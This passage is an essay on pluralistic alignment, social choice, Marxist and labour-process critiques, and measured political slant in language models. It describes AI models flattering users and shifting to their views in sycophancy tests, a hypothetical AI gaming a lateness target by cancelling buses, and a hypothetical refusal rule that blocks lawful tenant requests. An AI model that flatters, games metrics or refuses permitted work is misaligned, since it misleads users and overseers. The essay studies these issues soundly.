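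These are large gains, but language models wrote the reference list that Fu and colleagues describe as human perspectives. One model wrote the original entries, which people later reviewed, and another added more wherever a question had fewer than five. The results show that a small model can learn to cover such a list, which is different from covering what people think. Other tests stay closer to people's views, such as PluralEval, which checks answers against opinions taken from real discussions (*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, 2026). *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that models covering more viewpoints tended to score lower on political neutrality, so a model cannot do well on these tests merely by being bland.

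A model can match a population's overall opinion exactly and still misrepresent the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80 per cent prefer option A and one in which 20 per cent do. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still predicts correctly that half the population prefers A. They reviewed 70 works available by October 2026 and found only 29 that specified both a kind of pluralism and a real group of people to test it against. Only four of these tested Overton pluralism, and none did so separately for countries or subgroups.

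### Who votes, and on what

A conflict theorist can accept all these improvements and still object that somebody must decide who votes and what they vote on before a voting rule applies, and whether to obey the result afterward.

The college chatbot's developer asked its own customers, so students who could not afford the service had no say. In *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, Zhang and Lu would give more influence to the people AI systems expose to the most harm, including the workers who review disturbing content. They also argue that unequal power shapes what people prefer. Giving more influence to the most exposed is an attractive principle, but they do not explain how to measure exposure, and any measure would cause disputes about who deserved a larger say.

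Whoever writes the options also has power. In the colour example, each extra shade of green would widen red's lead over blue by two wins, and a language model can produce thousands of such near-copies. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) therefore treats resistance to duplicates as especially important in alignment. Too little variety is also a problem. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that people's preferences vary far more than the answers of leading models, so raters who choose between similar answers cannot express what they want. It proposed a new way of sampling answers for raters to compare, which helped standard methods learn a wider range of preferences.

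The order of voting can decide the outcome, a danger Dourado calls agenda control in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*. If the 23 voters choose between A and B before the winner faces C, C wins. If they start with B and C, A wins, and if they start with A and C, B wins. A chairman who knows their rankings can therefore get any of the three results through the order of voting alone.

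After the vote, the company still controls the model. It chooses β, which determines whether the model gives the answer preferred by a 40 per cent minority 40 per cent of the time or less than 2 per cent of the time. It can also discard the result, as it can when it invites the public to help draft a model's rules.

Measuring conflict does not necessarily reveal this power. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, score a group of people or AI systems by the chance that two members picked at random have incompatible goals. If a members want one thing, b want the opposite, and n is the total, the score is:

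2ab / (n(n − 1))

The score is 0.48 for 100 raters who split 60:40 and 0.51 for an even split, the highest possible with two goals. The full version allows for partly compatible goals and for how much each member cares. It also scores each issue separately, so two people can be allies on one issue and opponents on another.

If a warehouse owner disagrees with all 99 workers about cancelled shifts, the score is only 0.02, close to perfect harmony, even though the owner can impose the cancellations on everyone else. The score is low because the formula gives each person equal weight, and the owner is only one person in 100. Kierans and colleagues discuss dropping the assumption that each member is equally likely to be picked, but a version that reflected authority would first need a way to measure it.

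Researchers in social choice, the study of collective decisions, have considered these problems. Conitzer and colleagues discuss who should give feedback and what the options should be, and they suggest borrowing methods for selecting citizens' assemblies. Much of the field has been slower to do so. The survey of 94 papers found that most named no group, and in 2026 *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* still called the question of whose values to use "unaddressed".

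The objection applies to every vote, including the ones conflict theorists favour, since a union ballot also needs a list of members and a question. But union members can usually challenge the list, propose another question or replace officials who ignore them, while hired raters usually can't. A better method of combining preferences will not give raters or the public these powers, though a law or a contract could.

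### Standards that nobody votes on

Some writers reject pooled preferences as the target. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that even coherent and widely shared preferences can ruin a society. Where people regard bribes as normal, a model fitted to local preferences would help users pay them. Raters also tend to reward answers that agree with them, so training on approval can teach a model to flatter.

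Kazeev and Phan want AI to be competent within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. A model could write a persuasive sales pitch, for example, but could not invent a customer's testimonial. Within these limits, communities could still choose the language and conventions a model uses and make their own trade-offs between values.

Kazeev and Phan are right that some questions should not go to a vote, since a false count of injuries stays false even if most raters accept it. But somebody must still define the standards. Kazeev and Phan concede that enforcement has to be loose enough for people to keep using the product, and that a developer facing a law that compels false statements must either obey it or leave the market.

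Lawfulness is the most contentious of their standards because laws often reflect the interests of whoever had the power to make them. Kazeev and Phan defend predictable, impartial rules and do not claim that every law is just. Still, an AI could meet every standard and leave the warehouse workers no better off. It could cancel their shifts lawfully, report the savings accurately and tell them honestly what they had lost.

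### Keeping disagreement visible

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) points out that a model can seem pluralistic across its users while agreeing with the user in each conversation. If 60 users believe A and 40 believe B, a model that flatters them will answer A 60 times and B 40 times. Its answers match the split in the population exactly, but no user hears an opposing view.

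Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to admit the limits of a viewpoint, point out conflicts between values, and change position only when given a reason. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 198 trials and GPT-4o in 100, all on disputed questions. Both models tended to shift towards the user's view and did poorly at revising their positions for good reasons. The test was small and the models are no longer the newest, so it is weak evidence about current systems. The test also depends on a standard for what counts as a good reason, and Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about that too.

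This proposal would correct a weakness of steerable models, which can give people the outlook they ask for and leave them unaware of any other. Mouffe's followers should like it, since they think a healthy democracy needs open opposition. But open opposition does little for the losing side if that side has no way to act on its objections.

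## Class interests behind the word "humanity"

To a Marxist, raters who cannot act on their objections are in the usual position of workers. Someone else owns what they work with and decides what to do with the product.

The Marxist case against the phrase "human values" starts from the claim that people who own the means of production have interests opposed to those of their workers. On this view, the leading ideas in such a society make the owners' interests appear to be everyone's, and "human values" is one of those ideas, so an AI aligned with humanity as it now stands will serve the owners.

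### Ruling ideas

The claim about leading ideas comes from *The German Ideology*, where Marx and Engels argued in the 1840s that the class that controls material production also controls the production of ideas. People prized honour and loyalty while aristocrats ruled, then freedom and equality under the bourgeoisie, the class of business owners. A mill owner and a weaver can then sign a contract as free and equal persons, even though the weaver needs the wages to eat and only the owner can refuse the deal.

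A ruling class can present its own interests as those of humanity without anyone lying. In Marx and Engels' account, some of its members make their living by refining the class's illusions about itself, and the rest, who are busy running things, accept them. A class that is trying to gain power also has to claim to speak for the whole of society. An idea that serves one class can still be correct, though, and Marx and Engels thought this claim was partly true at first because the new class shares interests with other classes that are out of power.

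In *The Communist Manifesto*, Marx and Engels mocked German socialists who had rewritten French attacks on money and the state as reflections on the alienation of humanity. They complained that these writers had stopped speaking for workers and now spoke for "Man in general, who belongs to no class".

### The argument applied to alignment

Joel White, a philosopher of technology, makes the same criticism of AI researchers in *The Questions Concerning the Ethics of AI* (2026), an essay in the online publication &&&. He argues that capitalism divides humanity into owners and workers whose values conflict, so there is no single humanity for an AI to align with. He considers a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a weapon. The refusal may protect people, but in his view it treats violence as individual misconduct and ignores the economic system that profits from making arms. He concludes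 that the proper question is whether a technology serves socialism.

The weapon is a poor example, because workers have as much reason as owners to fear a home-made bomb. A better example would be one where the phrase "human values" hides a gain to one side. Suppose a company tells its raters to reward answers that reflect values everyone shares. The raters mark down an answer that recommends a strike, because it seems divisive, and accept one that recommends redundancies, because it seems businesslike. The company has then favoured employers while claiming to be neutral. Experiments on political slant in models, or records of who funds alignment research, might show whether this happens, but White argues from concepts and uses neither.

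His own claim that the interest of all humanity is necessarily socialist also invites suspicion, because it is what Marx and Engels would expect a rising class to say. That does not make it false, but people who are not already socialists need a further reason to believe it.

The Marxist argument that "humanity" disguises class interests applies only to value alignment. An employer who says "this system does what I want" is open about whose interests it serves, and Christiano's narrow definition of alignment does not mention humanity. Researchers could avoid much of the Marxist criticism by stating whom a system is meant to serve.

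### The common-ownership test

White tests any ethical question about technology by asking whether it takes the present economic system for granted, and whether it would lose its point if society owned the means of production in common and ran them democratically to meet people's needs. He applies the second test to hiring software. He thinks researchers who try to make such software treat applicants fairly are only sharing out access to exploitation, and that the problem would largely disappear once people no longer had to compete for wages.

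He does not apply the common-ownership test to alignment in the same way. Suppose a city's passengers and drivers own its buses together, and they ask an AI to reduce average lateness. Eight of the ten morning buses run on time and two run 30 minutes late, so the average is 6 minutes. The AI cancels the two late buses, and the average falls to zero because cancelled buses do not count. The passengers for those two buses are left waiting, even though no shareholder has gained anything.

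Something similar happened in the Soviet Union, where the state owned the factories. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because planners measured output by weight. White could answer that the Soviet state was not democratic, but democratic owners who reward weight will also get heavy chandeliers, at least until someone complains about them.

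Unreliable systems would remain as well, since a publicly owned laboratory could not count on its models to obey either.

The objective would probably change. A private bus company might tell its AI to maximise profit, and the AI might drop the route to a poor district. Passengers who owned the buses could decide to keep the route and pay for it with revenue from busier routes. They could also decide whether to use savings from the AI for lower fares or shorter shifts for the drivers, whereas a private company might pay those savings to shareholders.

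Common ownership might also slow the release of new models. In the two-developer game, a public that owned both laboratories would not care which finished first. Enmity would be zero, so both laboratories would be careful. But two publics in rival countries might care a great deal, and they could rush just as two companies do.

Even the hiring example is less simple than White suggests. A socialist hospital might still have more applicants than places for trainee surgeons, and software trained on old records might still reject women. He says the problem would not arise "in its current form", which is true, but it could arise in another form. A woman whom the software rejects this year also has good reason to want it fixed now, without waiting for a revolution.

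Much of the technical work on alignment therefore passes the test. White's criticism is better aimed at the people who choose the objectives.

### An economy aimed at growth

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion without using Marx's theory of class. They draw on post-growth economics, whose supporters want rich countries to pursue human wellbeing within environmental limits instead of GDP growth. They argue that if an economy is not aligned with those aims, there is no reason to expect the AI it produces to be aligned with them.

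White objects to who owns production, while O'Neill and colleagues object mainly to its purpose. The difference matters because a state that owns every factory may still pursue growth as hard as any company. O'Neill and colleagues also want to change ownership, either by turning the leading AI laboratories into collectively owned not-for-profits or by building an international institution like the physics laboratory CERN. They would cap data centres' energy use and tax the environmental damage, and they favour specialised tools over AI agents that make decisions for people.

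They also recommend satisficing, which means meeting a threshold on each of several measures without pushing any measure to an extreme. The bus owners might ask for average lateness below 5 minutes and no cancellations. This rules out the AI's first trick, but the AI could still make late buses skip stops. Satisficing removes the reward for going beyond the thresholds, but somebody still has to choose the right ones.

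O'Neill and colleagues warn that developers in a growth economy would be training AI to pursue exponential growth. That does not necessarily follow, because a company that wants growth can still train its chatbot on raters' choices. Its wish for growth then affects the chatbot indirectly, through the instructions it gives the raters, the products it builds and the time it allows for testing. Their claim about competition is more convincing. They expect the risks to be much lower in a post-growth economy, partly because companies would no longer race for profit, though they do not claim that the risks would vanish.

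### How work gets into a machine

Matteo Pasquinelli, a philosopher at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, makes a stronger version of the Marxist case because he tries to explain how class relations get into the design of AI. His labour theory of automation holds that machines develop by "capturing the form of the division of labor", and seldom through a lone genius applying science. People first split a job into simple steps, and then somebody builds a machine to do them.

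*Vectors for Workers*, a London lecture by Pasquinelli (2025), gives the example of the first plans for a computer. The French mathematician Gaspard de Prony had divided the calculation of logarithm tables among many people, using what Pasquinelli calls the method of difference. A table of squares shows how such a method works. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 differ by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each difference is 2 more than the one before. Someone who can only add can continue the table by calculating 9 + 2 = 11 and then 25 + 11 = 36. In the nineteenth century, Charles Babbage designed a machine, the Difference Engine, to do these additions.

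Babbage also saw that dividing work makes it cheaper. Suppose a job takes ten hours, two of which need a skilled worker at £30 an hour, while anyone can do the rest at £12 an hour. A skilled worker who does the whole job costs £300. Splitting the job cuts the cost to £60 + £96 = £156. The employer also learns exactly which parts of the job need skill, and so how few hours of skilled work to pay for.

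Pasquinelli thinks AI continues this history on a much larger scale, because models learn from the recorded work and speech of many people. In *The Automation of General Intelligence* (2023), the last chapter of his book *The Eye of the Master*, he adds that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt drew on the statistics of mental tests, which had helped rank people by ability, when he designed the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. He therefore considers ethical rules written into an AI inadequate, since they leave the wage system and property rights unchanged.

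The history is informative, but a technique can later serve other purposes. A hospital, for example, may use the same mathematics to find tumours. Pasquinelli also makes the theory hard to test by saying that all knowledge is a division of labour in a broad sense, because no invention could then count against it. Better evidence would come from a case in which engineers had two workable designs and left some record of why employers preferred one.

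### Machinists and the office

Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) gave historians a reason to look for such cases. It started the modern debate on the labour process, the way employers organise and control the work they have paid for. Pasquinelli summarises the three principles that Braverman found in Frederick Taylor's "scientific management". Managers collect the workers' knowledge of the job and turn it into rules, move the planning to an office, and then use their sole knowledge of the whole plan to dictate each step.

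Noble (1979), in *Social choice in machine design*, studied two designs for automating machine tools, such as lathes, which cut metal into parts. Skilled machinists traditionally ran these machines with cranks and levers, judging the cut by hand, ear and eye. After the Second World War, engineers looked for a way to make the machines run themselves.

General Electric and a few smaller firms developed one method, record-playback, in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and playing the tape back made more parts like it. In numerical control, the other method, planners used the blueprint to describe the part mathematically, calculated the cutting tool's path and broke it into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. Preparing these instructions did not require the machinist's skill, which record-playback relied on to make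 its tapes.

Numerical control won out over record-playback, partly for technical reasons. Noble acknowledges that the air force wanted complicated aircraft parts that record-playback could not make. Numerical control was also expected to save more on templates and fixtures. The air force spent at least $62 million on it between 1949 and 1959, and paid for more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories.

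But managers also liked the control it gave them. After seeing record-playback, one of them told the engineers, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." A consulting engineer who had worked on both methods told Noble that numerical control put the process firmly in management's hands, and asked why management shouldn't have it. General Electric had just been through the biggest strike in its history, led by machinists, and it kept its automation project secret.

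These remarks show that some managers wanted control, but not how much this mattered compared with the air force's money. Noble admits that he stresses control because other historians leave it out. According to *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in *Technology and Culture*, the historian Merritt Roe Smith faulted Noble's later book on the subject for neglecting economic explanations, and the labour historian David Brody called its approach dogmatic. In an exchange with Fallows in the *New York Review of Books*, Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company, objected that aerospace bureaucracies held fewer than 10 per cent of numerically controlled machines, and that in other workplaces the machines could raise a worker's skill.

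The managers did not get all they wanted, either. Drills wandered, tools wore down and programs contained mistakes, so somebody who understood metal had to stand by and deal with these problems. Firms that put unskilled people on the machines soon changed their minds. Noble criticises Braverman for assuming that managers get what they intend.

Machinists also found ways to slow the work down. Many set the speed dial at 70 or 80 per cent. Some managers responded by writing programs to run at 130 per cent, so that a machine with its dial at 70 ran at 91 per cent of its normal speed. Other managers locked the dials, but then the operators could not make the corrections needed to produce good parts.

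### The people who rate answers

Making a chatbot resembles both methods. The skill comes from workers, the raters, as in record-playback. But the planning is done in an office, as in numerical control, by the developer, who writes instructions on what counts as a good answer. Once the raters have trained the reward model, it takes over most of their scoring, whereas the machinist stayed in the workshop to make the next tape.

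Engineers have a good technical reason to ask raters only to compare answers, as they did for adopting numerical control. But a method chosen because it works can still leave workers with less say.

Companies often hire raters and other data workers through contractors or online platforms. Pasquinelli traces this kind of "microwork" to Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for small payments. Its workers helped label ImageNet, a collection of pictures important to the development of modern AI. O'Neill and colleagues describe data work as precarious and concentrated in poorer countries, with a few companies in richer countries keeping most of the value.

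Pay varies widely. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that Kenyans who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI through a contractor took home less than $2 an hour. They helped build a filter for harmful text, which is different work from comparing a chatbot's answers, but it also helped make the product acceptable to users. Raters in the United States earn much more, but *Wired* reported in September 2025 that more than 200 contractors who evaluated Google's AI products had lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and conditions. Google replied that they worked for a contractor, GlobalLogic, or its subcontractors.

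That reply shows one obstacle to organising, which is that the company using the ratings may not be the one that signs the contract. Distance is another obstacle, because two people rating the same chatbot may live on different continents, whereas General Electric's machinists saw each other every day and could stop work together. Some workers have found partial substitutes for this daily contact. Pasquinelli mentions Turkopticon, a site Lilly Irani helped create, where Mechanical Turk workers can review the people who give them tasks.

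Low pay and misalignment are separate problems. If a company doubled its raters' wages but kept the same instructions, it might get more careful comparisons, but the company would still decide what counted as a good answer. Common ownership could change both the wages and the instructions.

### Obedience at work

In a workplace, "aligned" can mean obedient to the employer. Suppose a shop gives its staff an AI assistant and tells it to discourage questions about overtime. An employee who has worked unpaid hours asks how to claim for them, and the AI politely recommends speaking to a manager. Like the landlord's eviction software, the system does what its owner wants.

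Pasquinelli argues that delivery and taxi platforms have automated the manager more than the worker. An algorithm assigns jobs and tracks the drivers, who still do the driving. This argument describes platforms well, but it is too narrow for AI in general because AI agents now do much of the work of programmers.

Noble's machinists kept some of their power because their machines were unreliable. Managers needed people who could tell when a program was about to ruin a part, and those people could also slow the work down. An AI that did exactly what managers intended would remove this source of bargaining power, even if its designers had never thought about labour relations. Reliability in a workplace affects how much the employer needs the staff, though alignment researchers tend to treat it as a benefit to everyone.

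A drill that wanders can injure the person standing next to it, so keeping machines unreliable is not a good answer. Noble describes a better one at a weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, in the 1970s. The factory had about as many workers as a General Electric plant in Massachusetts, made similar products and used the same types of machine. Only supervisors and programmers could edit the machines' programs at the American plant, but at Kongsberg the operators did so routinely. One programmer approved of this because the operator knew the job best.

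The operators in the Norwegian factory got to edit their own programs largely because they had a union that could argue about it. Noble gives more weight to the union's strength, favourable laws and a project in which the union hired its own computer researchers than to state ownership of the factory, which might seem to support White. The union also had a "data shop steward" who inspected every new system for features that could monitor workers. The steward regularly found them, because managers in a state-owned factory wanted control too, as Dahrendorf would have expected.

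### Interests that workers and owners share

The interests of workers and owners overlap a good deal, though White writes as if they were opposed throughout. Neither group wants an AI to wreck the machinery, poison the water or kill everyone. Workers who would lose their jobs if the company failed have some interest in its success, and a nurse may own shares in an AI company through a pension fund. A Marxist can accept all of this, because the theory requires only that some important interests conflict. But if other interests are shared, some talk of human values is accurate, and the critic has to show in each case that the phrase hides a conflict.

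Each side also has internal conflicts. The air force favoured a programming language for numerical control that needed large computers and mathematically trained programmers. This suited big aircraft companies but shut out many small ones, whose owners were also capitalists. Among employees, some programmers at General Electric feared that machine operators lacked the training to edit programs, and so helped to keep them from doing it.

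Noble describes an experiment in which a company let its machine operators work without foremen or a punch clock, schedule their own parts and learn some programming. Morale rose, fewer workers quit or missed work, and the shop scrapped fewer parts. Both sides gained, but the company ended the experiment after a few years. Managers said that the union wanted to extend the scheme and its bonus to other workers, and that this would cost too much. The union's business agent thought the company had stopped because it was losing control over its workers.

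## How technical designs carry politics

The design of the machine tools Noble studied affected who gave orders in the workshop. Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, cited Noble's research and asked more generally whether a machine or a bridge can be political in itself, or whether only the people who build and use it can be. He defined politics as arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within those arrangements. Many social scientists held that only the surrounding social or economic system mattered. Winner agreed that society shapes technology, but thought this view treated it like any other policy, such as taxation, and left nothing to learn from the devices themselves.

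Langdon Winner argued that people can settle a dispute through the way they design or arrange a device. He also argued that some technologies need a particular form of authority, or at least suit it very well.

### Settling a dispute by design

Winner's best-known example is Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's road and park building from the 1920s to the 1970s. According to Robert Caro's 1974 biography, Moses had about 200 bridges over the Long Island parkways built too low for buses. Some left only nine feet at the kerb for twelve-foot buses. White families with cars could drive to Jones Beach, Moses's celebrated park, but poor and black New Yorkers, who mostly used public transport, found it harder to get there. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

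In the mid-1880s, Cyrus McCormick II installed new moulding machines in his Chicago reaper factory at an estimated cost of $500,000. The machines, run by unskilled workers, made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process. But McCormick was fighting the skilled moulders' union and wanted to "weed out the bad element among the men". He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time they had helped him destroy the union.

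Winner thought a design could have political effects that nobody intended. Steps, kerbs and buses kept many disabled people out of public life mainly because nobody had considered their needs.

Researchers at the University of California developed the mechanical tomato harvester from the late 1940s. It had large effects that nobody seems to have plotted. Each machine cost more than $50,000, or about $50 a ton spread over 1,000 tons of tomatoes and $2 a ton over 25,000 tons. Studies found that it saved about $5 to $7 a ton over hand picking, so it made sense only on a large farm. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although those who remained produced more tomatoes in total. By the late 1970s, around 32,000 jobs had disappeared.

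Two scholars of the controversy concluded that the inventors had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner blamed a long-standing pattern in which public universities' farm research favoured big growers. Lawyers for a group of farmworkers and others sued the university for spending public money this way. The university replied that accepting the charge would force it to give up all research with any practical use.

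The university had a point, since almost every labour-saving invention harms somebody, and "political" means little if that is enough to make an invention political. The word is more useful where people had a real choice. Winner distinguished the choice of whether to adopt a technology from later choices about its features. Even after growers had the basic harvester, for example, adding electronic sorters changed its effects on wealth and power. He thought people had the most freedom when they first introduced a technology and lost it as they invested money and formed habits, so he wanted them to examine new technologies as carefully as new laws.

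### Technologies that need a certain kind of authority

The other claim is older. In 1872 Friedrich Engels asked anarchists to imagine that workers had already taken over the factories. A cotton mill would still run at the pace of its steam engine, so the workers would still have to keep fixed hours and obey whoever coordinated them. Engels concluded that authority would survive the revolution. Marx had argued more hopefully in *Capital* that machinery would eventually make the old hierarchy of labour obsolete.

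Winner thought such arguments often conflated stronger and weaker claims. A technology may be unworkable in practice without a certain form of authority, or it may only be "strongly compatible" with that form. The authority may be limited to the people who run the technology or extend to the society around them.

The atom bomb is Winner's clearest example of a technology that requires a particular form of authority. Any government that owns one, democratic or not, needs a strict chain of command to control it. This requirement covers only the handling of the bomb itself, and Winner wanted democracies to stop the habits of command from spreading to the rest of public life.

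If nuclear power stations ran on recycled plutonium, terrorists might try to steal it, and the state would have a reason to vet workers, tap telephones and perhaps even declare martial law after a theft. France has used recycled plutonium in reactor fuel since the 1980s and is still a democracy, though it sends armed escorts with the shipments. Its record counts against the claim that the technology requires authoritarian government, but not against the milder claim that it puts pressure on civil liberties.

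Supporters of solar energy said that small, scattered panels were well suited to local democracy, but not that panels required it. Winner doubted even this weaker claim of compatibility and expected the result to depend on the equipment and the institutions people built around it.

Winner was also wary of claims that a technology requires a particular form of authority. The historian Alfred Chandler had argued that railways needed a hierarchy of salaried managers because nobody else could keep trains safe and regular over long distances. Winner found the evidence impressive but pointed to worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia and assembly teams in Sweden as possible alternatives. He observed that people who asked for more democracy at work tended to be told that it was no way to run a railroad, which ended the discussion before anyone had weighed democracy against practical needs. The need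 for authority also depends on context, since a ship that may need a captain and an obedient crew at sea needs only a caretaker in dock.

### The dispute over the bridges

The Moses story changed as writers repeated it. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced it back to two people Caro had interviewed decades after the events, an engineer who had worked for Moses and a regional planner who had measured a bridge with a yardstick. Joerges also argued that Moses did not need low bridges to exclude buses, because American parkways banned commercial traffic anyway. Higher bridges would have cost more, and people could reach Long Island's beaches by other roads. Joerges still called Moses "an undemocratic scoundrel".

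Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper replied that the story was an urban legend and that more evidence about Moses's intentions would not settle it. They also printed a bus timetable. Berry (2015) recalled on a historians' mailing list that they had discussed publishing the timetable alone as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". But the timetable shows only that buses ran, and Caro, in a passage quoted in NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*, wrote that buses could still reach the beach by local roads but that those trips were long and arduous.

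Woolgar and Cooper concluded more broadly that "technology does and does not have politics" (quoted in Joerges 1999, *Scams Cannot be Busted*). Joerges answered that people who have to decide about a bridge usually need a more definite account, and added that he had never claimed to have the final version of the Moses story. His deeper objection was to Winner's theory, because he thought an object has power through the rules and rights that govern who may use it, and hardly ever through its shape.

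In 2017 Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning who had doubted the story, measured the bridges. According to History News Network's *Fact Check*, he compared 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period, and found Moses's substantially lower. The eastbound clearances averaged 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, and four were below eight feet. Campanella concluded that the engineer had probably told Caro the truth. The historian Kenneth Jackson still disagrees, because the landscape architect in charge of the design said the bridges were low to save money. The measurements are consistent with either motive.

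The bridges were unusually low, but Moses's reason is uncertain, and so is the number of people they kept away. The ban on buses weakens the story less than Joerges supposed. He mentions that supporters of buses won an exemption on the parkway from Washington to Mount Vernon after a long debate. The same exemption on Long Island would have been useless until somebody rebuilt the bridges. Stairs raise a similar problem for Joerges's theory, since a wheelchair user with a legal right to enter a library may still be unable to get up its steps.

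Winner's argument does not depend on the Moses example. The historian James Sumner pointed out in the same online discussion that the bridges take up only three paragraphs of the essay, and he found the case of nuclear power stronger. McCormick's purpose is better documented than Moses's, but he bought the machines rather than designing them, so his case is better evidence about adoption than about design.

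### Where political choices enter a language model

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether the city should cap rents, and then asks for help with a leaflet calling for a rent strike. The answers depend on choices people made earlier. Engineers selected the model's training text, which may include more writing by economists than by tenants' groups. Raters preferred some answers to others. The developer wrote rules about what the model should treat as controversial or harmful. If a letting agency runs the chatbot, it may have added a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users usually don't see.

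The developer may also have trained the model to refuse certain requests. For example, the developer's lawyers, who have no opinion about rents, might want the model to refuse to help anyone break a contract. The model would then draft a landlord's eviction notice, because that is lawful, but decline to write the leaflet, because striking tenants break their leases. The rule would favor landlords even though nobody intended it to, just as libraries shut out wheelchair users without anyone intending it.

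Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, warn against treating algorithms like bridges. A bridge can keep out the same people for decades because it doesn't change, while a social media feed constantly adjusts to its users' behaviour. Longo and Coeckelbergh think this makes the politics of algorithms less settled, though they accept that platforms also have lasting features, such as moderation policies.

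A language model falls between the two. Training fixes its tendencies until the developer retrains it or releases another version, but the developer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes. Winner's point that early choices become hard to change therefore applies less to developers than it did to road builders. It still applies almost as strongly to the tenant, who cannot change the prompt and may not know that it exists.

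### Attempts to measure political slant

Kronlund-Drouault (2024), in *Propaganda is All You Need*, tried to change models' politics. One experiment trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on Trotskyist texts. Language models represent words as long lists of numbers, and a smaller distance between two lists should mean that the model treats the words as closer in meaning. The distances changed as follows:

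| Pair of words | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stalin and Marx | 1,984 | 2,249 |
| Communism and authoritarianism | 1,523 | 5,345 |
| Fascism and capitalism | 2,199 | 385 |

One would expect these changes from Trotsky's followers, who regard Stalin as a traitor to Marx. But Kronlund-Drouault's caption describes the words as cherry-picked, and the table has no comparison with a model trained on, say, cookery books, which would also change the distances between words. The distances also don't show what the model would write. Another experiment trained a larger model to prefer Marxist answers and compared its replies with typical conservative, liberal and Marxist ones. Together, the experiments suggest that a developer can push a model towards a political position, but they don't reliably show how far.

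Comparisons between finished models provide better evidence. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues and varied the prompts. DeepSeek, from a Chinese company, consistently supported the Chinese government, while the other models mostly took the opposite side. The stance stayed the same in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, which the paper regards as substantial consistency, and changed in the other 98, or 45 per cent. Changing the language of the prompt had the largest effect of the methods tried, which suggests that some of the slant comes from the original training text. The same model may therefore give politically different answers to the same question in different languages.

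In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026) asked models how they would vote on matters that parliaments had already decided, instead of using abstract questionnaires. They compared the answers with the parties' recorded votes, which let them place models and parties on the same political map. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the models leaned left or towards the centre in tests based on the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, and showed a clear bias against right-wing conservative parties.

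Real votes are a good way to measure a model's political leaning, but a tendency to answer yes can skew the result. Suppose left-wing parties propose 60 of 100 motions, right-wing parties propose the other 40, and each side votes only for its own. A model that answers yes to every motion would agree with the left 60 times and the right 40 times, so it would look left-wing even if it had no political leaning. Researchers can check for this by reversing the wording of the motions.

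*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* also reports a 2025 Stanford analysis in which both Republican and Democratic users perceived a left-wing slant in models' political answers. Agreement between the two groups is stronger evidence than complaints from conservatives alone, who might object to any answer they disliked. However, *Poli-Bias* (2026), which concerns international conflicts, cites research from the same year on how political audits can pick up a model's tendency to flatter the auditor based on who the auditor appears to be. If the auditor seems to be an academic, the model may give answers associated with academics.

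There is fairly strong evidence that models up to 2025 have some left-wing slant, although the measured size of the slant depends on the method. This can be consistent with a Marxist account. Kronlund-Drouault argues that companies will train models to express the outlook of the class that owns them, but concedes that this does not explain conflicts over gender. A model can favour green policies and gay marriage and still treat wage labour as natural, so a finding that it leans left does not show that it threatens its owners. The Marxist account would therefore need a different test, perhaps one about strikes and ownership.

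### Whether harmless and honest models must lean left

Developers commonly aim for models that are helpful, harmless and honest. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) argues that harmlessness and honesty necessarily produce a left-wing slant. Training for harmlessness teaches a model to avoid cruelty, discrimination and exclusion, which are central concerns of progressive morality. Training for honesty teaches it to follow the best evidence, and people on the far right are more likely to reject the evidence on climate change and vaccines. Hagendorff cites research in which training models to be more truthful moved them to the left. He concludes that researchers who treat the slant as a defect are arguing against alignment.

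The argument is strongest on questions of fact. If one party's voters more often deny that the climate is warming, an accurate model cannot also be exactly midway between the parties. Calling its accuracy a bias would reward whichever side made more false claims.

Hagendorff's argument is weaker on harm. Hagendorff acknowledges that conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, and that developers' guidelines leave these out. The slant therefore comes partly from which values developers chose to include, and another developer could choose differently. Even a developer that cared only about harm would have to decide who can be harmed. Opponents of abortion believe that it harms a child, and its supporters believe that banning it harms women, so a model cannot tell which side is right from an instruction to be harmless.

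Hagendorff also compares left-wing and right-wing people and governments, and reports that the left is associated with less prejudice, less militarism and better public health. These are mostly correlations, and even if left-wing policy caused all the differences, that would not explain why a model trained to be polite and accurate should prefer one party's tax rates. In one experiment Hagendorff describes, GPT-4 answered questions as itself and then as supporters of different parties. Its answers as itself leaned towards the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and Labour in Britain, whose programmes include many positions that don't follow from being kind or scientifically accurate.

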